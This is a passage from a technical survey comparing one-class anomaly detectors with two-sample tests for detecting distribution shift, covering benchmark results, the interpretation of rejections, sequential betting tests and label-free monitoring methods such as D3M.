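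On the tissue images, MMD and the Fréchet distance both beat the New Physics Learning Machine. The Fréchet distance treats each sample as a single Gaussian and compares their means and covariances. For single numbers, its square is

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the sample means and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations. It has far less to estimate than a density ratio, which helps with 500 test images. The same two methods roughly matched the learned test on gravitational waves and lost to it on particle collisions and CIFAR-10.

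Only the butterfly result favours one-class detection. MMD and the Fréchet distance both compare two samples, so the tissue result shows that a simple two-sample comparison can be better than a flexible one when data are scarce.

### Controlled anomalies in the bulk and the tails

Grosso and colleagues compared SPARKER, their test with a few movable kernels, with a much wider range of methods. They calibrated every batch statistic on 300 anomaly-free samples at a 5% false-positive rate and measured power on 100 samples with anomalies, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance. If a method had a setting such as the number of neighbours, they usually combined several values into one test.

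In the simplest benchmark, normal inputs are single numbers that follow the curve e^(−x). A normal test sample has about 2,000 of them, and the reference sample has 20,000. The researchers added one of three narrow bumps, centred at 1.6, 6.4 or 9, or a broad excess over the tail. The number of added inputs is in brackets.

| Method | Bump in the bulk (90) | Bump in the tail (10) | Bump in the far tail (5) | Broad tail excess (90) |
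|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance, averaged | 9% | 55% | 82% | 69% |
| Density score, averaged | 26% | 29% | 28% | 95% |
| Isolation forest, averaged | 9% | 26% | 18% | 85% |
| Energy distance | 67% | 8% | 10% | 90% |
| MMD, 200 landmark points | 100% | 8% | 7% | 100% |
| New Physics Learning Machine, 1,000 kernels | 84% | 59% | 67% | 85% |
| SPARKER, five kernels | 92% | 80% | 86% | 94% |

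MMD and the energy distance detected the bump in the bulk far more often than the one-class scores did, but almost never detected the small bumps in the tails. The nearest-neighbour distance showed the reverse pattern. SPARKER did well in all four cases, though MMD was better at detecting the bulk bump.

The benchmark also compares the two approaches using the same fitted model, a self-organizing map, which represents the reference data by a set of prototype points. As a one-class detector, the map scores an input by its distance to the closest prototype. As a two-sample test, it counts how many test inputs lie closest to each prototype and compares these counts with those expected from the reference sample. The averaged distance detected 10% of the bumps in the bulk and 64% of those in the tail, while the counts detected 95% and 7%. The difference comes from how each method uses the map.

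### How averaging affects the result

The density score in this benchmark is simple enough to check by hand. If the density is e^(−x), then −log p is x, so the batch statistic is the average of the inputs. For a batch of 2,000 unshifted inputs, its expected value is 1 and its standard deviation is about 0.022.

| Added inputs | Rise in the average | In standard deviations | Expected power | Measured power |
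|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump in the bulk | 0.026 | 1.2 | 32% | 26% |
| Bump in the far tail | 0.020 | 0.9 | 23% | 28% |
| Broad tail excess | 0.086 | 3.9 | 99% | 95% |

The far bump's figure is low because its five inputs, though all extreme, are averaged with 2,000 others. Counting only the values above 8.5 would work much better. A normal sample contains 0.4 such values on average and has less than a 1% chance of containing three or more, while the bump adds about five. A test that rejects when it counts three or more would detect at least 90% of samples with the bump, compared with SPARKER's 86%. Counting values above 3.0, the usual threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on single inputs, would be nearly useless, because five extra flags are hard to detect on top of the 100 expected in a normal sample.

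Comparing the whole distribution of scores can also help. By a similar calculation, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the exact density scores would detect the bump in the bulk about 65% of the time, twice as often as a test on their average. This gain relies on the score preserving the order of the inputs, which it can't do for embeddings with many dimensions. Averaging is therefore partly responsible for the measured failures in the bulk, but a better way of combining scores can't recover differences that the scores don't preserve.

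Grosso and colleagues also tested the detectors on single inputs, at a 5% false-positive rate per input. The isolation forest, the nearest-neighbour distance and the map's prototype distance flagged every anomaly in the two tail bumps and none in the bulk bump. SPARKER flagged 94% and 93% of the anomalies in the tail bumps and 22% of those in the bulk bump. Although the isolation forest flagged every tail anomaly, its averaged score detected only 18% of the samples that contained them. SPARKER had trained on part of the data that contained the anomalies, while the other detectors used only the reference sample.

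### An empty centre and a change of width

The second benchmark has two dimensions. Normal inputs form four clusters at the corners of a square with sides of length 16, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 2 in every direction. In a test sample of about 4,000, the researchers added either 40 inputs inside one cluster or 4 in the nearly empty centre of the square. In two other versions, they added no inputs and instead changed the standard deviation of one cluster to 2.2 or 1.8.

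| Method | Added inside a cluster | Added in the centre | Cluster wider | Cluster narrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance, averaged | 8% | 76% | 96% | 0% |
| Density score, averaged | 6% | 49% | 97% | 0% |
| Typicality test | 4% | 30% | 77% | 73% |
| MMD, 60 landmark points | 28% | 18% | 21% | 91% |
| New Physics Learning Machine, 1,000 kernels | 30% | 14% | 71% | 90% |
| SPARKER, five kernels | 27% | 50% | 44% | 37% |

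No method was good at detecting the 40 inputs inside a cluster. They make up 1% of the sample and lie at a typical distance from the cluster's centre, so their average density score is only slightly higher than that of normal inputs.

The zeros in the last column have a different cause. When a cluster becomes narrower, its inputs move closer to their neighbours and into denser regions, so the average score falls. The test rejected only high averages, so its power was below its 5% false-positive rate. The typicality test, introduced earlier for generative models, uses almost the same average but rejects when it is unusually high or low, and it detected 73% of these changes. A developer who averages one-class scores should therefore check for a fall as well as a rise.

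The results also confirm that SPARKER's few local kernels are poorly suited to detecting a change of scale. MMD and the New Physics Learning Machine were much better than SPARKER at detecting the narrower cluster.

When applied to single inputs, a coordinate-wise detector missed the four inputs in the centre of the square. It scores how far an input lies in the tails of each coordinate, and inputs in the centre have typical values on both. The isolation forest and the nearest-neighbour distance flagged all four.

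### A broad excess in simulated particle data

The third benchmark is more realistic. It simulates pairs of muons, heavier relatives of the electron, with five measurements for each pair. These exclude the pair's combined mass, which best reveals the anomalies. Three of the four anomalies are new particles, whose decays form a bump at a mass of 200, 300 or 600 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). The fourth is a smooth excess that grows towards high masses. After selection, a normal sample has about 8,000 pairs, and each anomaly adds between 10 and 60.

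| Method | Particle at 200 GeV | At 300 GeV | At 600 GeV | Smooth excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density score, averaged | 37% | 31% | 41% | 92% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, averaged | 36% | 35% | 40% | 85% |
| Typicality test | 17% | 6% | 12% | 82% |
| MMD, 1,000 landmark points | 8% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| New Physics Learning Machine, 1,000 kernels | 36% | 47% | 30% | 51% |
| SPARKER, two kernels | 38% | 70% | 70% | 71% |
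| SPARKER, five kernels | 33% | 47% | 32% | 35% |
| SPARKER, both combined | 37% | 64% | 66% | 64% |

Scores fitted to the reference sample alone detected the smooth excess best, with powers of 92%, 85% and 82%, compared with 71% for SPARKER's best version. The excess falls where normal pairs are rare, so many of the added pairs raise the average score. Grosso and colleagues write that SPARKER had the highest power of all methods on both the new particles and the smooth excess, but their table contradicts this for the smooth excess.

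Using two kernels also makes SPARKER look better than it would in practice, because a developer wouldn't know beforehand that two were better than the five used by default in the paper's applications. Five kernels gave about half the power of two for the heaviest particle and the smooth excess, and about two-thirds for the particle at 300 GeV. With five, SPARKER did worse than the averaged density score in three of the four cases. The combined version is a fairer guide because it accounts for trying both settings. It was clearly better than the one-class scores for the two heavier particles, about equal for the lightest, and worse for the smooth excess.

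### Striped textures and machine-written verse

Grosso and colleagues then applied the default five-kernel version to embeddings of real images and text. In one experiment, they mixed photographs of striped textures into samples of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and used the 1,000 outputs of an ImageNet classifier as the embedding. When a sample contained ten striped textures, SPARKER had a power of 46%, while the methods designed for outlying anomalies had less than 20%.

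The classifier assigns striped textures to known classes such as "zebra" with high confidence, so a detector based on its uncertainty tends to accept them. The reference sample of 10,000 photographs also contains striped objects, so the textures fall in a region that already holds some normal inputs. They show up as a higher share of inputs in that region than in the reference sample.

Grosso and colleagues generalize from this result that, with a large enough reference sample, new kinds of input reappear as an excess among normal ones. Whether this happens depends on the encoder. If it places the new inputs in a region that normal inputs never reach, a larger reference sample won't add normal inputs there, and a one-class detector can flag the new ones individually.

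The text experiment used the language model Llama 3 to write out passages from Dante's *Divine Comedy* and mixed these lines into samples of 1,000 lines. A sentence encoder turned each line into 384 numbers. When 5% of the lines were machine-written, SPARKER flagged nearly every sample, and its power was at least five times that of the methods plotted for comparison.

The model's writing habits probably made this task easier. Many of its lines began with the same few phrases, including one that never occurs in the poem. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but near-duplicates still form tight clusters in an embedding, and a test made of a few local kernels is well suited to detecting these. They also limited the model to a small set of likely words when it chose each word. More varied machine-written text might be much harder to detect.

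### Aerial photographs

Almansour and Tonguz tested methods from three open-source libraries without proposing one of their own. Their encoders were three classifiers trained on one collection of aerial photographs, and the shifted photographs came from two other collections. They ran batch tests from two of the libraries on windows of 16, 32 and 64 photographs. The third library supplied six scores for single photographs.

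Most batch tests detected more shifted windows as the windows grew, but their detection rates in small windows differed widely. For one of the classifiers, a Cramér–von Mises test, which uses the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions, detected most shifted windows even with 16 photographs. A test based on the Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, detected few at that size but more in larger windows. On the same data, the six single-photograph scores had an AUROC between 0.713 and 0.773. Almansour and Tonguz conclude that batch tests detect shifts better, while single-photograph scores respond faster.

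These figures don't show which method is better, because even the weakest single-photograph score could support a strong batch test. Suppose its values are Gaussian with equal spread on normal and shifted photographs. An AUROC of 0.713 then means that shifted photographs score 0.8 standard deviations higher on average. The average score over a window of 16 photographs varies less than a single score, so the same difference is 0.8 × √16 = 3.2 standard deviations of that average. At a 5% false-positive rate, a test on the average would detect about 94% of shifted windows. With the best score, which has an AUROC of 0.773, it would detect over 99%.

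Much of the apparent advantage of batch tests may therefore come from using 16 or more photographs at once. To isolate the effect of the method, the researchers would have needed to average the single-photograph scores over the same windows and calibrate both kinds of test to the same false-positive rate. The reported detection rate covers only shifted windows, so a method that raised an alarm on every window, including normal ones, would score 100%.

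The experiment is also the easiest case for a batch test, because every photograph in a shifted window comes from the new collection. If only 10% of the photographs in a window of 64 had changed, averaging the best score would detect about 21% of the windows. The study's more useful, practical finding is that the same batch test can behave differently across encoders and collections, so a developer should try several tests on data similar to what they expect in use.

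### Comparisons by other groups

Grosso, Bright-Thonney and Philip Harris co-wrote the AutoSciDACT and SPARKER papers, which provide the main evidence for learned two-sample tests. Each paper's results favour a test that some of its authors helped to develop, on benchmarks that its authors chose. Most of the SPARKER paper's benchmarks contain the rare local anomalies that SPARKER was designed to detect. However, both papers report cases in which their test performs worse than another, and the SPARKER paper calibrates all batch statistics in the same way.

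Koch, Schürch and colleagues, a separate group, reached a similar conclusion about medical images. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2022) argues that out-of-distribution detectors miss a change in the mix of patients, and that two-sample tests can detect it in synthetic data and in microscope images of tissue. A longer study, *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023), explains why the detectors miss it. If a hospital treats mainly one subgroup of the original patients, all its images lie within the support of the original distribution, so no single image is atypical. This group isn't entirely neutral either, because one member, Arthur Gretton, helped develop MMD and the deep-kernel test.

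The argument is sound for single images but too strong for averaged scores, because a subgroup can lie within the support and still have a lower density than the rest. Suppose a detector flags 5% of all patients' images but 15% of those from one subgroup. A batch of 200 images from that subgroup alone would produce about 30 flags instead of 10. That excess of more than six standard deviations would make the change detectable, even though most of the images would still look normal individually.

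Almansour and Tonguz weren't evaluating a test of their own, but they measured the two approaches differently. None of these studies both comes from a neutral team and compares the two approaches at the same false-positive rate.

### Injected anomalies and real changes

When researchers inject anomalies, they usually know that nothing else has changed. Bright-Thonney and colleagues drew the normal part of each test sample from the same classes, in the same proportions, as the reference sample. In practice, recording conditions and the mix of normal inputs also drift, and a sensitive two-sample test responds to those changes too.

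Their search for the Higgs boson in real collision data from the Large Hadron Collider used a reference sample from simulations, which don't match the detector's data exactly. The p-values from real data differed noticeably from those the researchers expected from simulations, and were sometimes higher and sometimes lower. They attribute this to the mismatch, which their analysis did not correct for. Even a direct fit to the most informative variable gave no highly significant result, partly because the dataset was small. However, the inputs that the learned test scored as most anomalous clustered near the Higgs boson's true mass.

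Small differences between ordinary datasets can also produce a stronger signal than rare anomalies. Bright-Thonney and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, which was designed to match it, using test samples of 1,500 images. With most kernel widths, the difference exceeded ten standard deviations, compared with about three for 1% anomalies in other experiments. If a developer used one collection as the reference sample and the other as new data, the test would reject the null hypothesis whether or not the new data contained an unknown class.

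Such differences also affect a one-class detector, but the practical consequences can be smaller. Suppose a slight change in lighting raises the share of normal photographs it flags from 5% to 6%. A reviewer then has one more photograph in every hundred to check. In a batch of 10,000, the same increase is 4.6 standard deviations, so a two-sample test that responded to it would reject almost every batch.

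## Interpreting a two-sample test that rejects

A test that rejects a batch because the lighting has changed is correct, since the two distributions differ. But the rejection does not show that the difference is large, that it harms the model or that anomalies caused it. Other rejections are false alarms, which become common when inputs depend on one another or when a developer runs many tests. A developer should rule out false alarms and changes such as lighting before searching the batch for anomalies.

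### An outdated or unrepresentative reference sample

A two-sample test doesn't show which sample is unusual. If the reference sample contains only summer photographs, an ordinary winter batch will fail. An ordinary batch will also fail if the developer has updated the encoder but kept reference embeddings from the old one. Embedding the reference inputs again with the new encoder fixes this mismatch.

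The developer can check the reference sample by running the test on recent batches that someone has inspected and found normal. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test should reject about 5 in 100. If it rejects 40 in 100, a new rejection is weak evidence of anomalies. It multiplies the odds that a batch contains an anomaly by only 1/0.4 = 2.5, instead of 1/0.05 = 20, even if the test rejects every batch that contains one.

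Using last week's data as the reference sample keeps it current but can hide a slow change. If a drone takes 1,000 photographs a week and the share showing beaches rises by one percentage point a week, from 10% to 30%, the share differs by less than one standard deviation between consecutive weeks but by more than eleven between the first and last. A fixed reference sample is therefore worth keeping alongside the moving one.

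### Changed proportions of known classes

*A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) compares samples of handwritten digits that differ only in which digits they contain, such as 2, 4, 8 and 9 in one sample and 3, 4, 7 and 9 in the other. The distributions differ, so a test should reject, even though every image is an ordinary digit. If a monitor meant to detect unknown kinds of input relied on that rejection, it would raise a misleading alarm.

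A classifier's labels can show whether the proportions have changed. The classifier in the earlier example is right on 90% of beach photographs and 90% of others, so when the true share of beaches is b, it labels a share 0.1 + 0.8b as beaches. If it labels 34% of a batch as beaches, the estimate of b is (0.34 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.3. The developer can then draw a reference sample with 30% beaches and repeat the test. If this test doesn't reject, the new proportions may be enough to explain the first rejection. If it rejects again, something else has probably changed too.

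This estimate assumes that each class looks the same as before. A new class that the classifier mistakes for beaches would inflate b, and the second test can detect the new class only if its embeddings differ from those of real beaches.

A change in the proportions of different kinds of input can improve accuracy. If a model is right on 95% of beach photographs and 85% of others, its overall accuracy rises from 86% to 88% when beach photographs go from 10% to 30% of the data.

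### Correlated inputs

Consecutive video frames resemble each other, and so do the queries in one user's session. A batch of such inputs contains less information than its size suggests. If n inputs come in sessions of c inputs each, and any two inputs in a session have correlation ρ, an average over the batch is only as precise as one over

n / [1 + (c − 1)ρ]

independent inputs. For 1,500 queries in sessions of 20, with a correlation of 0.5, that is about 143. If both samples have this structure, a test that compares the share of queries on one topic and treats them as independent rejects about 55% of normal batches instead of 5%.

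Shuffling whole sessions between the samples, as described earlier for scenes, corrects this if the sessions are independent, but they may not be. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that exchangeability is hard to justify once a language model is in use, because users adapt to earlier responses, retrieval sources change and tools create feedback loops.

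A more cautious approach is to compute the statistic on many past normal batches, keeping their inputs in the original order. With 200 batches from different days, the tenth-highest value is a threshold with a false-positive rate of about 5%. This threshold accounts for correlation within a batch and ordinary variation between days, provided the past days are typical of future ones.

### Small differences in very large batches

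With enough data, a test can detect a difference too small to matter. If the share of beach photographs rises from 10.0% to 10.2%, the difference is about 0.15 standard errors with two samples of 1,000, but 4.7 with two samples of a million, which gives a p-value of about 0.000003.

*Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) measures this effect with an artificial difference between sets of CIFAR-10 embeddings. When only the sample size changed, MMD with the median rule detected the difference in 3 of 20 runs at 780 images per sample and in every run at 10,000 or more.

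The remedy is to estimate the size of the difference as well as compute the p-value. In the example with a million photographs, a 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 0.12 to 0.28 percentage points. For whole embeddings, the held-out accuracy of a classifier two-sample test gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two distributions.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) show in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* that a model's error rate can't change by more than the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, as long as the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. A distance of 0.2% can therefore lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. However, a classifier that barely beats chance at telling old inputs from new ones doesn't prove that the distance is small, because a better classifier might tell them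 apart more accurately.

### Repeated testing

At a 5% false-positive rate, a test has a 95% chance of passing a normal batch. The chance of passing twenty independent normal batches is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. An hourly monitor runs twenty tests in less than a day.

The Bonferroni correction would set the significance level for each of the twenty batches at 0.25%, but a monitor that runs indefinitely has no fixed number of tests to divide by. The developer might instead choose the level from an acceptable frequency of false alarms. Hourly tests at 5% produce 1.2 false alarms a day on average, and at 0.1% they produce about one every six weeks.

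A developer may also add data to a single batch and test again after each addition. These tests share data, so false alarms build up more slowly than they would with independent tests. For a simple comparison of means, testing twenty times at equal intervals at the 5% level gives about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm. If the testing continues forever, a false alarm is practically certain.

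Testing a fresh batch is a useful check because two independent normal batches both fail at the 5% level only 0.25% of the time. But a short attack may end before the second batch arrives, and an outdated reference sample can make two normal batches fail.

### Tests that stay valid under continuous monitoring

Sequential tests allow a developer to look at the result after every input. A common method treats the test as a betting game, as *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) explains. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the distributions differ:

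W_t = W_{t−1}(1 + λ_t V_t)

Here V_t is the payoff at step t, which is at least −1, and λ_t is the fraction of the wealth bet, chosen before the next input arrives. If the distributions are equal, the payoff averages zero or less, so no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average. Ville's inequality, which *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) uses for such tests, then implies that the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A test that rejects when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the developer checks it.

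In the drone example, each step could pair one new photograph with one fresh reference photograph. The payoff is 1 if only the new one shows a beach, −1 if only the reference one does, and 0 otherwise. If beaches have risen from 10% to 30% of photographs, 27% of pairs have a payoff of 1 and 7% have a payoff of −1. If half the wealth is bet each time, it grows by about 6% per pair and reaches 20 after roughly 50 pairs.

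If beaches have risen only to 12%, the same stake is too large and the wealth shrinks. The best stake is then about 10%, and the test needs around 2,900 pairs. The developer doesn't know the size of the shift, so the test must set the stake using earlier data. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) does this for a kernel test by choosing the stake estimated to grow the wealth fastest. With a characteristic kernel, the test eventually rejects if there is a real difference.

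*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) notes that betting tests often lose substantial power when the maximum sample size is fixed, so an ordinary test is usually better for a single planned batch. Wealth lost during normal operation also delays detection. If half the wealth is staked on each pair, 200 normal pairs typically reduce it to about 0.006, and the shift to 30% beaches then takes about 134 pairs to detect instead of 50. Restarting the game regularly shortens the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

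Correlated inputs can cause false rejections in these tests too. If the next video frame is almost certain to match the last one, the gambler can profit from that similarity even though the overall distribution hasn't changed.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1

CIFAR-10.1 shows how little a p-value reveals about a shift. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected this dataset for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* to check whether image classifiers had overfitted to the original test images. They took new photographs from the same source, an archive of 80 million small images, and matched the proportions of 250 keywords, so the share of stealth bombers among the aeroplanes, for example, was about right. One researcher selected about 9,000 candidates and another removed unclear ones. After removing near-duplicates, they had about 2,000 images.

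Two-sample tests can still tell CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 apart, as described earlier. Bright-Thonney and colleagues got a significance of more than ten standard deviations with most kernel widths, but only 2.2 with the narrowest. They compared the same two distributions each time, so the significance depends partly on the kernel. It also depends on the amount of data. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) shows that using more images from CIFAR-10, the larger collection, increases power even when the number from CIFAR-10.1 stays the same.

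When Recht and colleagues tested 30 classifiers, the shift lowered the accuracy of common ones from about 93% to 85%. The size of the drop depended on the classifier. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) later reported that the best classifier fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, a loss of 2.9 points, while an old network fell from 88.5% to 78.2%, a loss of 10.3. A p-value from comparing the images can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't depend on which classifier the developer uses.

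If people labelled both collections by the same rule, the old network's drop in accuracy also implies a total variation distance of at least about 10% between them, so the difference is not trivial despite the careful matching.

The p-value also does not identify the cause. Recht and colleagues suggest that the collections may contain easy and hard images in different proportions. For example, if a classifier is right on 99% of easy images and 60% of hard ones, raising the share of hard images from 15% to 36% would lower its accuracy from 93% to 85%, even if no image were anomalous.

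### Testing whether distributions are close enough

One response is the closeness test that Zhou and colleagues propose, mentioned earlier, which checks whether the distance between the distributions exceeds a tolerance ε. The distance is a rescaled version of MMD. With a Gaussian kernel, it is

D = MMD² / (4 − A_ref − A_test)

where A_ref and A_test are the average similarities within each sample. For more concentrated distributions, where the same MMD² is easier to detect, the denominator is smaller and D is larger. In the earlier example with eight values, MMD² is 0.586 and both averages are 0.350, so D is 0.586/3.3 = 0.18.

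With m inputs per sample, the test rejects at the 5% level if the estimate of D exceeds

ε + 1.645 σ/√m

where σ measures the estimate's variability. For ε = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, this threshold is 0.117 with 150 inputs and 0.057 with 15,000. It approaches the tolerance as the batch grows but never falls below it, so a tiny difference no longer causes a rejection just because the batch is large.

To choose ε, Zhou and colleagues recommend measuring D between two datasets whose difference has proved acceptable. If there is no such pair, a developer can add noise to normal data and use the largest amount that seems harmless.

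One experiment divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into ten groups by how much a classifier's confidence differed between ImageNet and a newer collection, ImageNetV2. The average gap in each group ranged from 0.154 to 0.241. ε was set using the group with a gap of 0.186, and the test used 150 images from each collection. It rejected groups with gaps up to 0.186 about 5% of the time, and those with larger gaps more often.

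In this experiment, the classifier's behaviour changed more when the distance was greater. A developer without labels has to assume that this holds for new shifts too, but it may not. A uniform change in brightness could move every embedding without affecting the predicted labels, while a shift that moves a small group of inputs across a decision boundary could change their predicted labels with little effect on the overall distance.

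### Testing for harm without labels

Nguyen and colleagues instead look for signs that the model has become less accurate. Their method, D3M, uses the fact that several models can fit the training data equally well but disagree on unfamiliar inputs. It has three stages:

1. Train the classifier with a final layer that gives a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single one.
2. Draw many batches of normal inputs. For each batch, sample several alternative sets of predictions, count how often each set disagrees with the classifier's usual predictions, and record the highest disagreement rate.
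3. Do the same for each new batch, and raise an alarm if its highest rate is in the top 10%, say, of the rates for normal batches.

For instance, if 90% of normal batches of 50 inputs have at most 6 disagreements, a new batch with 11 raises an alarm. The method doesn't need the training data after the first stage.

The table shows how often each method detected the shift to CIFAR-10.1 at a nominal false-positive rate of 10%. Detectron is an earlier method that trains models to disagree with the classifier on the new batch.

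| Method | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Deep-kernel MMD | 24% | 10% | 5% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 5% | 3% | 4% |

With 50 images, the two disagreement methods usually detected a harmful shift that the other three methods almost always missed. But on records of heart patients from different hospitals, the classifier test detected 98% of shifts with 50 patients, while D3M averaged 69% and varied widely between runs.

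Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to test a harmless shift. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed in later years, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell clearly and all the methods detected the change.

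Without labels, D3M has to assume that the rule linking inputs to labels hasn't changed. If a hospital starts using a better treatment and patients with the same records now survive, the predictions become wrong without any increase in disagreement between models. D3M can also miss mistakes that all the plausible models share, such as labeling dogs as cats.

Disagreement can also rise while the classifier remains accurate. The theory rules this out only if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is a limit on the total variation distance and ε is the normal error rate. For κ = 10% and ε = 5%, the threshold is 30 percentage points, so the guarantee is of little use for mild shifts.

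### Adding a few labels

A small number of correct labels can replace these assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label most inputs and people to label a few. The human labels correct the second model's bias. If the error rate is 12% according to the second model's labels on the unlabelled inputs, and the human-labelled inputs have an error rate of 20% by the human labels but 15% by the second model's, the estimate is

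12% + (20% − 15%) = 17%

The monitor averages such estimates over time and computes a lower confidence bound that stays valid at every step. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the normal error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the second model labels badly, though detection is slower in that case. The guarantee requires the human-labelled inputs to be a random sample of current inputs.

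In the experiments, each step supplied one human-labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones, and the monitor was allowed at most a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. As noise in CIFAR-10 images increased, the true error rate passed the tolerance at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the human labels. A third monitor, which used no human labels, raised no alarm during the experiment.

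In a second experiment, a language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error rate passed the tolerance at step 280. The alarm using both kinds of label came at about step 500, and the one using only human labels came at about step 530. Much of the delay comes from averaging over the whole history. After 1,000 normal steps, a 10-point rise in the error rate must last another 1,000 steps to raise the average by 5 points.

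### When the test does not reject

Failing to reject does not show that the distributions are equal. In the experiment with 780 CIFAR-10 embeddings per sample, the test missed a real difference in 17 of 20 runs. A developer can measure the test's power on simulated shifts, as described earlier. If the power to detect the smallest shift that matters is only 15%, a non-rejection is weak evidence that no such shift occurred.

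Zhou and colleagues suggest reading a non-rejection in a closeness test as "within tolerance", which is safe only with a large enough sample. In the example with 150 inputs and a tolerance of 0.05, the test would miss a true distance of 0.10 about two times in three. To show that the distance is acceptable, the developer needs an upper confidence bound below the tolerance.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati et al., 2026) applies this stricter standard to a model's error rate. The system labels a random sample of recent inputs and computes an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is above a chosen limit, the system abstains or hands inputs to a person, and may then retrain the model or restore an earlier version.

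If the limit on a model's error rate is 15%, a single check that finds 24 errors in 200 labelled inputs would not justify continuing to use the model normally. The estimated error rate is 12%, but the 95% upper bound is about 16.5%. With 96 errors in 800 inputs, the estimate is the same but the upper bound falls to about 14%, so the model could stay in use even if a two-sample test had rejected the batch.

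## Finding the anomalous inputs in a batch that failed the test

A rejected batch of 1,000 inputs may contain only 50 anomalies, and the p-value doesn't identify them. But the batch contains unlabelled examples of the anomaly, which a one-class detector doesn't have during training. A classifier trained to separate the batch from the reference sample can therefore rank the inputs by how likely they are to be anomalous. A developer can also combine a one-class detector's scores for single inputs into a test of the whole batch.

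### Ranking anomalies without labels

Dividing the mixture formula by p_ref gives

p_test(z) / p_ref(z) = (1 − λ) + λ p_anom(z) / p_ref(z)

A classifier trained to separate the two samples estimates the ratio on the left, as does the loss described earlier. This ratio rises whenever p_anom/p_ref rises, so both ratios rank inputs in the same order. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, p_anom/p_ref is the best score for telling anomalies from normal inputs. With enough data, the classifier therefore learns the best ranking without labelled anomalies or the value of λ.

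The reference sample doesn't even have to be clean. Amram and colleagues describe a method called classification without labels, which uses two samples with different, unknown shares of anomalies, f₁ and f₂. If L is the density of anomalies divided by that of normal inputs, the ratio between the samples is

[f₁L + (1 − f₁)] / [f₂L + (1 − f₂)]

This ratio increases with L whenever f₁ is larger than f₂. At a point where L = 10, a batch with 5% anomalies gives a ratio of 1.45 against a clean reference sample and 1.33 against a reference sample with 1% anomalies. The anomalies in the reference sample don't change the ranking, but they make the differences smaller and harder to learn.

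The method requires normal inputs to have the same distribution in both samples. Physicists looking for a new particle of unknown mass guess a narrow range of masses, take the collisions inside it as one sample, and use those on either side to build the other. Similarly, if an attack seems to have lasted an hour, a developer could use the queries from that hour as one sample and those from the hours before and after as the other.

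### Dropping the low-density assumption

*Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) traces this use of unlabelled data to Blanchard, Lee and Scott's *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2010), which reduces the problem to ordinary classification. The reduction follows from counting flagged inputs. If a rule flags a share a of normal inputs and a share b of anomalies, it flags

(1 − λ)a + λb

of the test sample. Among rules with the same false-positive rate a, the one that flags the most test inputs also catches the most anomalies. A developer can measure both the false-positive rate and the share of test inputs flagged without any labels, using data that the rule was not trained on.

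Suppose two rules each flag 5% of normal inputs, but the first flags 7.1% of the test sample and the second flags 4.75%. If λ is 5%, the first rule catches (7.1 − 4.75)/5 = 47% of the anomalies and the second catches none. These results match the earlier ones for the dense cluster, where the first rule flags the values closest to 0 and the second flags those farthest from 0.

This argument does not require anomalies to have low density under p_ref. A one-class detector needs a guess about where anomalies lie, which Steinwart and colleagues express as a background distribution µ. Here the test sample replaces artificial data from µ, so we can estimate where the anomalies are from the sample instead of guessing.

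### From a ranking to a probability

By Bayes' rule, the chance that a test input at z is anomalous is

λL / (1 − λ + λL)

If λ is 5% and anomalies are ten times as dense as normal data at z, the density ratio there is 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45. Anomalies contribute 0.5 of that, so the chance that a test input at z is anomalous is 0.5/1.45, or about 34%. The table gives other values for λ = 5%. The third column assumes that the classifier was trained on equal numbers of reference and test inputs.

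| Anomaly density / normal density | p_test / p_ref | Classifier's probability of "test sample" | Chance that a test input there is anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 49% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.45 | 59% | 34% |
| 19 | 1.90 | 66% | 50% |
| 100 | 5.95 | 86% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 50.95 | 98% | 98% |

A classifier output of 50% means that the two samples are equally dense at that point. Only 5% of test inputs there are anomalous, so the output is not the probability of an anomaly.

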